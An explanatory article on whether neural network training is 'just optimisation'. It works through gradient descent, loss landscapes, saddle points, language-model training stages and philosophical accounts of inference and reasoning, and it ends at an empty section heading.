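# Is Neural Network Training Optimisation Rather Than Reasoning? Loss Landscapes and the Dispute Over What They Show

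## How a neural network is trained

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes an input, such as an image or a piece of text coded as numbers, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies, adds and applies a simple fixed operation, and the last layer gives the output. The weights usually start out random, and a training program changes them little by little until the network's outputs come close to those in a set of examples. Chatbots, image generators and programs that predict the shapes of proteins all get their abilities this way.

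The review *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2025) states, "At its core, neural network training is an optimization problem." In mathematics, optimisation is the search for the inputs that make a function as small or as large as possible. Some argue that if training only searches for numbers that fit the data, neither the search nor the resulting network reasons or understands anything. The philosopher Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, grants that networks are literally sophisticated curve fitters but holds that they often understand something of what they model. Judging between these positions requires knowing what the search consists of.

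### Parameters, loss and gradient

A network with two weights, a and b, can illustrate most of how training works. Its first layer multiplies the input x by b and its second multiplies the result by a, so it computes f(x) = abx. If the correct output in every training example equals the input, y = x, then the network fits the examples whenever ab = 1.

Training needs a single number for how badly the network is doing, and that number is the loss. A common choice is half the squared difference between the output and the right answer. For the example x = 1, y = 1 this gives

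L(a, b) = ½(1 − ab)²

and further examples on the same line only multiply the expression by a constant.

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss rises when that parameter increases slightly and the others stay put. Here the two slopes are

∂L/∂a = −b(1 − ab) and ∂L/∂b = −a(1 − ab).

Taken together they point in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. With θ standing for all the parameters at once and ∇L(θ) for the gradient, the update rule is

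θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Gradient descent is this rule, applied over and over.

Both weights, a and b, start at 0.5. Their product is 0.25, so the network turns an input of 1 into 0.25. The target is 1, so the loss is ½ × 0.75² = 0.281. The slope for each weight is −0.5 × 0.75 = −0.375, and with a learning rate of η = 0.1, each weight rises by 0.0375 to 0.5375. The product is now 0.289 and the loss 0.253. After ten steps, both weights are about 0.849 and the loss is 0.039. After twenty, the loss is below 0.001 and both weights are approaching 1. Each update uses only an error, two slopes and a subtraction, but the product of the weights comes to represent the rule y = x, even though the calculation never states it.

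### What backpropagation computes

A two-weight network can be differentiated by hand, but for a large one, software uses backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus from the output back towards the input. In the small network, the forward pass computes the first layer's result, 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and then the output, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The backward pass starts from the slope of the loss with respect to the output, 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. Multiplying that by the first layer's result, 0.5, gives the slope for a, −0.375. Multiplying −0.75 by the weight a gives the slope with respect to the first layer's result, and multiplying that by the input gives the slope for b, also −0.375. With any number of layers, the calculation for each layer reuses the slopes already computed for the layer above it.

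The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) explains that one backward pass yields the entire gradient, whereas calculating forward from the inputs takes a separate pass for every parameter. The backward method requires more memory, because the program has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass uses them.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used "back-propagation" for the whole procedure of repeatedly adjusting weights to shrink the error. Today the word usually means only the calculation of the gradient. A separate method, of which gradient descent is the simplest, then uses the gradient to adjust the weights. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams also reported that the units in the middle of the network, whose values the examples do not specify, came to represent important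 features of the task.

In practice, each step estimates the gradient from a small random batch of the data rather than all of it. This method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), makes each step quick to compute but somewhat noisy. Most large models are trained with a refinement of SGD. The best known, Adam, keeps running averages of each parameter's slope and squared slope, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so that every parameter gets its own step size. For example, *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026), a research paper on network design, trained its largest language models on ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words) with a variant of Adam. Each update used 196,608 tokens, for about 51,000 updates in all. The learning rate rose to 0.0004 over the first 800 updates and later fell to a tenth of that.

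### The loss landscape

The two weights can be treated as a position on a map, and the loss as the height of the ground there. This surface is called the loss landscape, and gradient descent moves across it using only the slope at its current position. A minimum is a point with no lower point nearby. In the example, every point with ab = 1 is a minimum, because the loss there is zero and can never be negative. There are infinitely many of these minima, and they form a curve with two branches that includes (1, 1), (2, 0.5), (10, 0.1) and (−1, −1). A run from (0.5, 0.5) heads for (1, 1), while a run from (2, 0.1) with the same learning rate ends near (2.05, 0.49).

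The gradient gives the slope of the loss landscape, and second derivatives give its curvature. The Hessian is the table, or matrix, of all these second derivatives. For the two-weight network it has b² and a² on the diagonal and 2ab − 1 in the other two places. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along certain perpendicular directions, and the largest of them is the sharpness. At any minimum of the example, one eigenvalue is 0, because the loss is constant along the valley floor, and the other is a² + b². The sharpness is therefore 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, derives the same expression for a family of losses that depend only on the product of two weights, with one extra factor for the curvature of the loss itself. Low sharpness is called flatness, and researchers disagree about whether flat minima make better networks. In this example the flatter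 minimum does not make a better network, because (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function.

The slopes are also 0 at the origin, where both weights are 0, but this point is a saddle point rather than a minimum. The Hessian there has 0 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are +1 and −1. The loss rises if the weights move in opposite directions and falls if they move together, like the ground at a mountain pass. A run that starts exactly at the origin stays there. One that starts nearby with b exactly equal to −a converges to the origin, but even a tiny deviation from that line eventually leads it to a minimum.

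Adding layers changes the shape of the saddle. *Learning deep linear neural networks* (2019) proves that, for networks that only multiply, the origin is a saddle whenever the inputs and outputs in the data are correlated, but that with three or more layers it has no direction of negative curvature. With a third weight c, for example, the loss is L = ½(1 − abc)², and every second derivative at the origin is zero. The loss still falls in some directions from there, but the second derivatives don't show which.

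Networks that only multiply are a standard object of study. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, count them among the field's solvable models, because they keep many behaviours of real training while the mathematics stays tractable. But they omit the nonlinear operation that a practical network puts between its layers, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without that operation, a network could compute only straight-line relationships, however many layers it had.

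Generalisation is good performance on examples that training did not use, and which therefore play no part in the loss landscape. The two-weight network with ab = 1 generalises perfectly. It was trained only on x = 1, but it also gives the right output for x = 7. If someone had mismeasured the single training example and recorded y = 1.1, training would have settled at ab = 1.1 with a loss of zero, and every output on new data would be ten per cent too high. A low loss on the training data therefore doesn't guarantee good generalisation. A large network can generalise even worse by storing its examples one by one, which researchers call memorisation.

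### From raw text to a language model

Current language models are trained by the same procedure but have far more parameters. In November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, so the model's loss landscape has 2.8 trillion horizontal directions, compared with two in the example. The model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. Kimi K3, which Moonshot trained further to make K3.1 Pro, uses 104 billion per token, according to *Kimi K3* (2026).

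The first and longest stage is pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token that might come next. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over the text. If it gave that token a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39, and at 0.5 it is 0.69. A network that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would have a loss of about 11.8. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, used a vocabulary of that size for the model it presents in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, in batches of up to 94.4 million, so pretraining took at least about 350,000 updates. DeepSeek used Muon, a newer method than Adam, for most of the weights and a variant of Adam for the rest.

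A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering questions or following instructions. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically requests paired with good responses. They usually still minimise cross-entropy, now on the tokens of the response. Some add a step called direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers and a loss that falls as the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model of 16 billion parameters that went through this step between ordinary fine-tuning and the final stage.

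That final stage is reinforcement learning. Here the examples contain no text to imitate. The model writes several answers to the same problem, something scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity to be optimised is the average score the model can expect, and training raises it, which amounts to lowering its negative. In a simple version of the method the update follows

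Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄) ∇ log p(answerᵢ)

where Rᵢ is the score of an answer, R̄ the average score of the group and p the probability the model gave to that answer. Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two of them are correct. With 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25, so the two good solutions enter with a weight of +0.75 and the six bad ones with −0.25. Nobody has to differentiate the score. It can come from a program that compares a number or runs a test on some code, because the gradient passes only through the probabilities. How much this stage adds to a model's reasoning, over what pretraining already put there, is a disputed matter.

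DeepSeek first fine-tuned separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, and applied reinforcement learning to each. It then trained one final model to match the output probabilities of more than ten of these specialists on text that the final model had written. The loss at this stage measured the mismatch between the final model's probabilities and the specialists'. For tasks that no simple program can check, DeepSeek used the same network to write and grade the answers, and trained both abilities together. The picture of a walker on fixed ground fits this last method loosely at best, because the height of the ground depends on a grader that changes with every step.

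### What happens after the updates stop

A finished model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. The model can still use new information, because its output depends on everything in its input. If the input defines four invented words, for example, the model can translate a sentence that uses them. Using information in the input this way, without changing the parameters, is called in-context learning. Developers rely on it when they test a model that has had no fine-tuning. After pretraining alone, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model correctly answered 92.6 per cent of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with eight worked examples before each question.

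A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its final answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use partial results in later steps, and a longer chain lets it do more computation on the problem. Writing the chain involves no gradients or weight updates, but training does shape how the model writes it. DeepSeek-V4, for example, has three settings for reasoning effort, which its developers produced by varying the penalty on long answers and the amount of text the model could work with during reinforcement learning.

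## What optimisation, inference and reasoning mean, and whether they exclude one another

Someone who calls a neural network "just optimisation" may be making any of three claims. The process claim is that updating the parameters during training is optimisation and not reasoning. The explanation claim is that optimisation over the loss landscape is enough to explain what training produces. The product claim is that the finished network cannot reason or understand because optimisation made it. It is easy to argue for one claim and conclude another, but each could be true while the other two were false.

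The process claim could be true on its own. Each update of the two-weight network f(x) = abx takes only a little arithmetic, which few people would call reasoning. Yet the runs from (0.5, 0.5) and (2, 0.1) ended at different minima, so the landscape alone does not explain the outcome. The update rule also does not prevent a much larger network from learning to draw inferences from its input.

To test the explanation claim, suppose a loss has a single minimum and a mathematician finds it with pencil and paper, deriving each line from the one before. The loss fully explains the result, but the mathematician found it by reasoning. If the network at that minimum worked out its answers by inference, the product claim would be false too.

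If reasoning had to involve lasting changes of belief, the product claim could be the only true one. Training ends with fixed weights, so on that view no finished network could reason, even if the training itself had been reasoning and chance in the starting weights had decided which network came out.

### Optimisation and inference

An optimisation problem consists of a set of candidates and a function to minimise or maximise over them. In training, the candidates are parameter settings and the function is the loss:

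θ* = argmin L(θ)

where "argmin" stands for the setting at which L is smallest. People use "optimisation" both for the problem and for methods of tackling it, including methods that only get close to a solution. The candidates can be anything that one can score, such as weights, delivery routes, probability distributions or plans of action.

"Inference" is more ambiguous. Engineers use it to mean running a trained model. In Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to unknown quantities, it means working out how probable each possible value is, given the data. The resulting distribution is called the posterior, and *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) equates inference with computing it. Philosophers usually mean a person's step from some beliefs to others. *What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) gives the example of someone who remembers that it rained in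 the night and concludes that the streets are wet.

### Reasoning as a change in view

Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, argues that reasoning is a procedure for revising beliefs and differs from logical proof because logic contains no rules for such revision. Someone may believe p and also believe that if p then q. Logic guarantees that q is true if both beliefs are. But if q is absurd, the sensible response may be to give up p. If q is acceptable, there may still be no point in adding it, since a mind that stored every consequence of its beliefs would soon fill up with trivialities. Harman (1986), in *Change in View*, treats the revision of intentions in the same way.

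Harman, Bienkowski and colleagues (1987), in *Measuring Change and Coherence in Evaluating Potential Change in View*, propose two basic principles for revising beliefs: other things being equal, minimise the change and maximise the explanatory coherence of the resulting view. This is nearly an optimisation problem. They tried to make it exact with a counting rule, under which a revision may not add more new beliefs than new explanations, but the rule failed on ordinary cases. If Albert says that Jack is a philosopher, a listener may infer that Albert believes it and wants the listener to know it. These two new beliefs together explain only one thing, why Albert spoke. Harman and colleagues replaced the rule with a more complicated test, and disagreed among themselves about whether counting would ever work. So they had no agreed function to minimise, but none of them thought the language of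 minimising and maximising was foreign to reasoning.

### The taking condition

Boghossian thinks that a change of belief needs something more to count as an inference. *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian, 2018) describes a gloomy person who, on thinking "I am having so much fun", always goes on to think about how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought causes the second because of its content, but the fun is not the person's reason for believing in the suffering. The example does not meet what Boghossian calls the "taking condition", which says that a thinker who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and must draw the conclusion because of that.

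The condition is part of Boghossian's wider view that inference is something people do, can do well or badly, and are responsible for. On this view machines do not infer, because "we don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning", though we may blame their designers or users. Boghossian also excludes the visual system and non-human animals, including the piping plover, a bird that fakes a broken wing to lure predators from its nest but stops doing so for an animal it has learned is harmless. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith counts this as reasoning, because the bird combines new information with stored information. Boghossian doesn't deny that birds or machines process information in this way, but he doesn't think it is the kind of inference for which a thinker can be held responsible.

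*Against the Taking Condition* (McHugh and Way, 2016) collects the main objections. If taking is a belief that the premises support the conclusion, then anyone who infers must have a concept of support, but small children seem to reason without one. The belief that fingerprints on the weapon support the butler's guilt, for example, also seems to be inferred from a general principle about fingerprints, and that inference would need a taking of its own. It is also unclear how the taking leads to the conclusion. If it works as an extra premise, the thinker must then take the enlarged set of premises to support the conclusion, and so on forever, a regress that Lewis Carroll described in 1895.

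Boghossian answers that basic takings come from intuition, the vivid impression that a conclusion must be true if its premises are. These takings can also guide a thinker without further inference, just as a tennis player's general intention to hit a backhand whenever the ball comes to the left guides the stroke. Boghossian says the taking is tacit in quick inferences like the one about the wet streets.

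Several philosophers would drop the taking condition. Wright (2012) does so because of the regress, and Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot account for all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) proposes a different test, that a good account should explain what is wrong with inferring a conclusion while judging that the premises do not support it. McHugh and Way think a much weaker requirement could explain this, namely that the thinker must not take the premises to be irrelevant.

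By appealing to tacit takings, Boghossian may also lose the sharp line between people and machines. According to *Inferential transitions*, a taking can be implicit in a transition between roughly language-like mental representations if rules built into the system guide the transition. If so, whether a machine can infer depends on its representations and rules, and we would have to look inside the machine to find out.

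### One gradient step under each definition

One update of the two-weight network moves both weights slightly and lowers the loss, so it is an optimisation step. The update produces one new setting of the weights rather than a distribution over settings, so it is not Bayesian inference as it stands.

Harman's definition is a closer call. The rule for gradient descent also has this form:

θ_new = argmin [ ∇L(θ_old) · (θ − θ_old) + ‖θ − θ_old‖² / 2η ]

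The gradient term predicts how much the loss will change, and the squared distance penalises large moves. Setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero gives the usual update rule. Each step therefore balances a better fit against the amount of change, much as Harman's reasoner balances coherence against conservatism. But the penalty measures change in weights, while Harman is concerned with change in beliefs. Moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) covers a long distance in weight space but leaves every output the same. The nearest thing to a belief in this network is the product ab, the slope of the line it computes, and one step changes that only a little. Harman, in *Change in view* (2008), treats explicit belief as a representation that is either in memory or not, so a small change in the slope neither adds nor removes an explicit belief.

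The step clearly fails Boghossian's condition, because nothing in it represents the training example as support for the new weights and no thinker could be held responsible for the calculation. This supports the process claim for a single step. But optimisation is not the reason it fails, since a random change to the weights would also fail, and the mathematician who minimised a loss by algebra would pass.

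### Inference carried out by optimisation

Many people use Bayesian updating as their model of learning from evidence. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 80 per cent of the time, and both possibilities are equally likely at the start. The coin is tossed once and lands heads. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by the probability of heads under that hypothesis, then divides each product by their sum, 0.65. The probability that the coin is biased rises from 0.5 to 0.4 / 0.65 = 0.615.

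The calculation involves no search, but the same answer solves an optimisation problem. Khan and Rue (2021), in *The Bayesian Learning Rule*, start from the known result that the posterior is the distribution q that minimises

E_q[loss] + KL(q ‖ prior)

Here E_q is the average under q, and the loss of a hypothesis is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the data. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are the same. In the coin example, the total is 0.458 if the probability of bias stays at 0.5, and 0.916 if it rises to 1. The total is lowest, at 0.431, when the probability of bias is 0.615.

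Whether updating of this kind is reasoning depends on the account of reasoning. Harman doubts that finite creatures can do it except in special cases, because the memory and computation required can grow exponentially. A statistician who takes the heads as evidence of bias and a spreadsheet that returns 0.615 have solved the same minimisation problem, but on Boghossian's account only the statistician is inferring.

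In larger models the total that Bayes' rule divides by, the probability of the data, is often too expensive to compute. Blei and colleagues use the example of sorting n observations into K clusters, where the direct calculation has a term for each of the Kⁿ possible assignments. With three clusters and 50 observations that is about 7 × 10²³ terms. Variational inference avoids the sum. It restricts attention to a manageable family of distributions q over the unknowns z and looks for the member that maximises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

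ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(z, x)] − E_q[log q(z)]

This works because of an identity:

log p(x) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ p(z | x))

The left-hand side depends only on the data x and the model, so any change in q that raises the bound must reduce the distance to the true posterior by the same amount, even if p(x) is unknown. For the coin, log p(x) is −0.431. Leaving q at 0.5 gives a bound of −0.458, which is 0.027 below log p(x), and setting q to the posterior makes the two equal.

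The main alternative to variational inference, Markov chain Monte Carlo, approximates the posterior by drawing samples from it. It is usually slower, but its approximation approaches the exact posterior the longer it runs, while variational inference tends to underestimate the posterior's spread. Blei and colleagues stress that the two methods solve the same problem. A statistician can therefore infer with or without optimisation, so calling a procedure optimisation does not settle whether it is inference, at least in the statistical sense.

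Ordinary training is a different matter, because it searches over single parameter settings and not over distributions. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, found conditions under which SGD gives a distribution anyway. If the learning rate stays constant, the noise from the random batches keeps the parameters bouncing around a minimum, and over time the places they visit form a cloud. The learning rate that brings this cloud closest to the posterior is

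η* = 2SD / (N · Tr(BBᵀ))

where S is the batch size, D the number of parameters, N the number of training examples and Tr(BBᵀ) the total variance of the gradient between examples. With ten times as much data the best rate is a tenth as large, because the posterior is narrower. In their tests on linear and logistic regression, which are far simpler than deep networks, the cloud could come close to the true posterior.

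The result requires Gaussian noise that is about the same everywhere near the minimum, small steps, and a loss that curves upwards in every direction. Even the two-weight network fails the last condition, because its minima form a valley with a flat floor. Mandt and colleagues add that their assumptions often fail early in training, while SGD is still approaching a minimum. Developers also usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training and keep only the final weights, which discards the spread that made the process look like inference. These limits apply to a single run and leave open whether SGD samples functions in a Bayesian way across many separate runs.

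Khan and Rue derive gradient descent from Bayesian inference. They restrict q, the distribution over the network's weights, to bell-shaped distributions of fixed width, so that only the centre can move, and lower the average loss under q by a form of gradient descent. Replacing that average with the loss at the centre gives ordinary gradient descent. They describe non-Bayesian solutions as "crude approximations of Bayesian ones", but say they do not claim that this derivation explains why the algorithms work well.

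The two-weight network shows how crude the approximation can be. If q has a variance of 1 in each weight, the average loss is lowest when q is centred at (0, 0), the saddle point of the ordinary loss, where the network always outputs zero. With a variance of 0.01, the best centre is about (0.995, 0.995) or its mirror image, close to minima that gradient descent could also find. So the Bayesian reading of gradient descent is reasonable when the distribution is narrow compared with the features of the landscape. But the analyst has to choose that width, because the training program does not compute it.

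### Reasoning as the minimisation of an energy

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, goes further and makes optimisation part of what reasoning is. In this approach a network learns an energy function E(x, y), which is low when an answer y fits a situation x and high when it doesn't. Answering means searching for

y* = argmin E(x, y)

with x fixed. In a sudoku, x would be the printed digits, y a way of filling in the rest, and the energy could be the number of broken rules. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, apply the idea to planning. A system with a model of how the world responds to actions can start from a desired outcome and use optimisation to find actions that lead to it. In a press release from Logical Intelligence (2026), a company that sells energy-based systems and whose research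 board LeCun chairs, LeCun says that "true reasoning should be formulated as an optimization problem".

This search takes place while the system is answering, after training has fixed its parameters. *Energy-Based Transformers Are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* presents networks that search in this way. They learn to assign an energy to each pair of input and candidate prediction, then adjust the prediction until its energy stops falling. LeCun objects that pure language models do no such search when they answer, though he does count generating many candidate answers and selecting the best as reasoning through search. He therefore faults pure language models for optimising too little when they answer, not for having been trained by optimisation.

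The proposal would be too broad as a complete definition, since a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl also minimises an energy. In LeCun's own examples, however, the candidates represent something, such as a future state of the world or the solution to a puzzle. These examples show that an optimisation process can plausibly count as reasoning, but not that every gradient step does.

### What "best described" can mean

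Someone who accepts that optimisation and reasoning are compatible could still argue that optimisation is the best description of a neural network. Freeborn compares the two descriptions using terms from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. On the scientific image, deep learning systems "are best described as highly elaborate curve fitters", while on the manifest image, roughly the world as people ordinarily encounter it, they look like agents with some ability to understand. Which description is best depends on what one wants to know.

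In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe an information-processing system. At the computational level, a cash register adds prices. The algorithmic level covers how it represents the numbers and what steps it follows, such as adding decimal digits and carrying. The implementation level covers the gears or transistors that carry out those steps. These descriptions are compatible, so the presence of transistors is no evidence that the machine isn't adding. Training and the finished network can each be described separately at these three levels.

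| Level | Training | A finished language model |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Find parameters with a low loss | Give probabilities for the next token |
| Algorithmic | Gradient descent or a refinement of it, with backpropagation | The internal representations and steps that lead from the text to the probabilities |
| Implementation | Arithmetic on chips | Arithmetic on chips |

"It is optimisation" describes training at the computational level. Whether a language model reasons is mostly a question about the algorithmic level of the finished model, and one can know everything about how the model was trained without knowing whether it reasons.

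One argument still favours the training column. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. Specialists understand the code, but they can inspect every weight and still be unable to say how the network tells a cat from a dog. They therefore argue that, for now, people understand such a network best by knowing its architecture, loss function and learning rule, and which data it was trained on.

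They also give a reason to expect that no short account of the trained network exists. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player needs only three rules to never lose. Nobody has found anything similar for Go, where any short list of rules leaves out a great deal that would improve play. Everyday knowledge is even harder to summarise. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and a famous song features red ones. No principle generates these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them.

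Physics can summarise very complicated systems. LeCun cites the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas while ignoring the position of every molecule, as a model of good abstraction. Lillicrap and Kording answer that the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and may carry traces of events as far back as birth. This makes a short, complete working model unlikely for complex tasks. Partial models can still be accurate about particular abilities, and Lillicrap and Kording accept that they may be useful.

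Lillicrap and Kording's preferred description of a network, the recipe for training it, leaves out a good deal. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) objects that the data set is part of the recipe and is not compact. It suggests that shorter descriptions of the trained networks may exist, since only certain sets of weights do well on real images. The recipe also omits the random starting weights, without which it doesn't determine the particular network that training produces. Even with those weights added, the recipe is complete only in the way that a short program for printing the digits of π is complete, which fixes the trillionth digit but has to be run before anyone can learn what that digit is. The recipe is the more useful description for building a better network, as Lillicrap and Kording say, but it is little help in finding out why a network called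 one particular cat a dog, or whether it reached an answer by recalling it or by working it out.

Lillicrap and Kording apply the same argument to brains. They advise neuroscientists to concentrate on how brains develop and learn, because the rules for this may be far simpler than the circuits that result. If a system did not reason because its learning rules described it compactly, then people would not reason either. Lillicrap and Kording do not draw that conclusion about people or artificial networks.

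## Local minima and saddle points in high dimension

Gradient descent can stall wherever the slope is zero. Researchers long feared that a large network would usually end up in a poor local minimum, with a loss well above the lowest available. Early experience supported this fear. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, recall that the small networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s often trained unreliably, which helped push the field towards methods with convex losses, which have no poor local minima. People who later trained larger networks noticed that repeated runs ended at different weights but performed about equally well. If poor minima are rare in high dimension, the shape of the landscape partly explains why training works.

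### Counting the signs of the curvature

A critical point is any point where the gradient is zero. It is a local minimum if all the eigenvalues of the Hessian there are positive, and a saddle point if their signs are mixed. If each of the N eigenvalues were independently positive or negative with even odds, all of them would be positive with probability 2^−N, which is one in four for N = 2 and about one in a million for N = 20. For a network with millions of parameters, practically every critical point would then be a saddle point, where the loss still decreases in at least one direction.

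But the eigenvalues of a matrix are not independent. With two parameters, the Hessian has two diagonal entries, p and r, and the same number q in the other two places. Both eigenvalues are positive only if p and r are positive and pr is greater than q². Random signs meet the first condition a quarter of the time, and the second makes the event rarer still. For a standard random symmetric matrix, Dean and Majumdar (2008), in *Extreme Value Statistics of Eigenvalues of Gaussian Random Matrices*, give the exact probabilities as 0.146 for N = 2 and 0.025 for N = 3, where independent signs would give 0.25 and 0.125. For large N the probability falls roughly as

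exp(−0.2747 N²)

which is about 10^−48 for N = 20. The eigenvalues behave like electric charges that repel one another along a line. They normally spread out evenly on both sides of zero, and it is very unlikely that all of them will crowd onto one side.

The Hessian at a critical point of a random function is not a matrix of this kind either. Dean and Majumdar note that for random Gaussian functions, a standard model of a random landscape, the probability that a critical point is a minimum falls only as exp(−ψN), where ψ depends on the function. Minima are therefore much more common than the N² formula implies. *On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization* (Pascanu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2014) describes Bray and Dean's 2007 result that almost all critical points of such a function lie close to a curve on which the share of negative eigenvalues rises with the function's value.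 At critical points halfway between the lowest and highest values, half the eigenvalues are negative and many are close to zero. A local minimum has no negative eigenvalues, so its value is almost certainly near the lowest.

This theory allows many local minima, as long as they have low loss. It also concerns functions drawn at random, whereas a network's loss comes from particular data and an architecture with many symmetries. Even the two-weight network does not fit the theory, because its minima form a continuous curve.

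### Testing the theory on networks

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, looked for the same pattern in small networks. Gradient descent tends to leave saddles, so they used Newton's method to find them. Newton's method divides the slope in each direction by the curvature. Where the curvature is negative, this reverses the step, so the method moves toward saddles as readily as toward minima.

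For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the researchers shrank the images to 10 × 10 pixels and ran 200 searches for critical points. Half began near points that 20 training runs had passed through, and half began from random weights. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they trained 100 networks for between 10 and 300 passes through the data and searched from the resulting weights. In both cases the critical points lay along a rising curve, with a larger share of negative curvatures at higher loss. However, the eigenvalues did not follow the distribution the theory predicts, and a great many were close to zero. Most of the searches started near a training path, so the sample may not represent critical points elsewhere.

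A saddle can delay training without trapping it. In a direction with curvature −λ, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the saddle by 1 + ηλ. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the distance grows tenfold in about 24 steps if the curvature is −1, but takes about 23,000 if it is −0.001. The loss barely changes for most of those 23,000 steps, so the saddle looks like a minimum. Dauphin and colleagues trained a network with seven hidden layers to compress and reconstruct digits, and SGD stalled at an error of 1.0. They then switched to a method that divides each slope by the absolute size of the curvature, which keeps the step pointing downhill, and the error fell to 0.57. The previous best was 0.69. A saddle would explain the stall, but so would a long, gentle slope, since the new method also takes larger steps there.

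Choromanska and colleagues tried to derive the pattern from the structure of a network. They wrote the output as a sum over every route from an input to the output, where each route contributes the input times the weights along it if all its units are active. They then made several simplifying assumptions:

- Every route has its own independent random input, although in a real network many routes share one.
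- Whether a route is active is a matter of chance and has nothing to do with the input.
- A smaller set of distinct weights, spread evenly over the network, can stand in for all the weights.
- The sum of the squared weights is fixed.

Under these assumptions the loss has the same form as the energy of a spin glass, a physicist's model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins. Mathematicians had already shown that the lowest critical points of a large spin glass form layers. The lowest layer, just above the global minimum, contains only local minima. The next also contains saddles with one downward direction, the one after that adds saddles with two, and so on. Above these layers, local minima become exponentially rare as the system grows.

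The accompanying experiment trained 1,000 networks at each of five sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden units, on the shrunken digits. After rescaling, the larger networks' final test losses were closer together. The correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 in the smallest networks to 0.41 in the largest, so reaching the lowest training loss mattered less.

The experimental result has held up better than the derivation. Choromanska and colleagues called their own assumptions "possibly unrealistic", and *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) states that they do not hold. The assumption about active routes is an especially serious problem. If activity is independent of the input, the network's average output is a linear function of the input, as it would be without the nonlinear operation. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023),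 more recent work no longer tries to derive an explicit link to spin glasses and instead studies gradient descent on similar functions. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, still list the independence and redundancy assumptions as unverified for practical networks.

### Exact results and flat saddles

Exact proofs are possible for linear networks, which only multiply their inputs by weights. Pascanu and colleagues describe the first such proof, by Baldi and Hornik in 1989, which showed that in a network with one hidden layer and fewer hidden units than inputs, every critical point except the global minimum is a saddle. In *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, Kawaguchi (2016) proved that linear networks of any depth and any widths have no poor local minima under the squared loss. Kawaguchi also showed that deeper networks can have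 saddles with no negative curvature, like the one at the origin in the three-weight example.

*Training (very) deep ResNets* (Peyré, 2026) gives a recent example of how flat such saddles can become. In a residual network, each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Peyré, who credits the analysis to Raphaël Barboni, presents an exactly solvable loss with no poor local minima, but its saddles flatten as the network gets deeper. At depth eight, eight minima with zero loss surround a single saddle at −8.

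A simple loss has the same features. Let each of L layers multiply its input by 1 + z/L, where z is a complex number that all the layers share, and let the loss be the squared distance from a target b:

|(1 + z/L)^L − b|²

The saddle is at z = −L, where the product is zero. At a distance r from it, the product has size (r/L)^L. With eight layers and r = 1, that is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the loss is almost the same as at the saddle and the gradient is close to zero. A run that enters this region could stay there for a very long time. But a network that starts with small corrections begins near z = 0, and whether it comes close to the saddle depends on the target and the step size.

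### Poor minima in nonlinear networks

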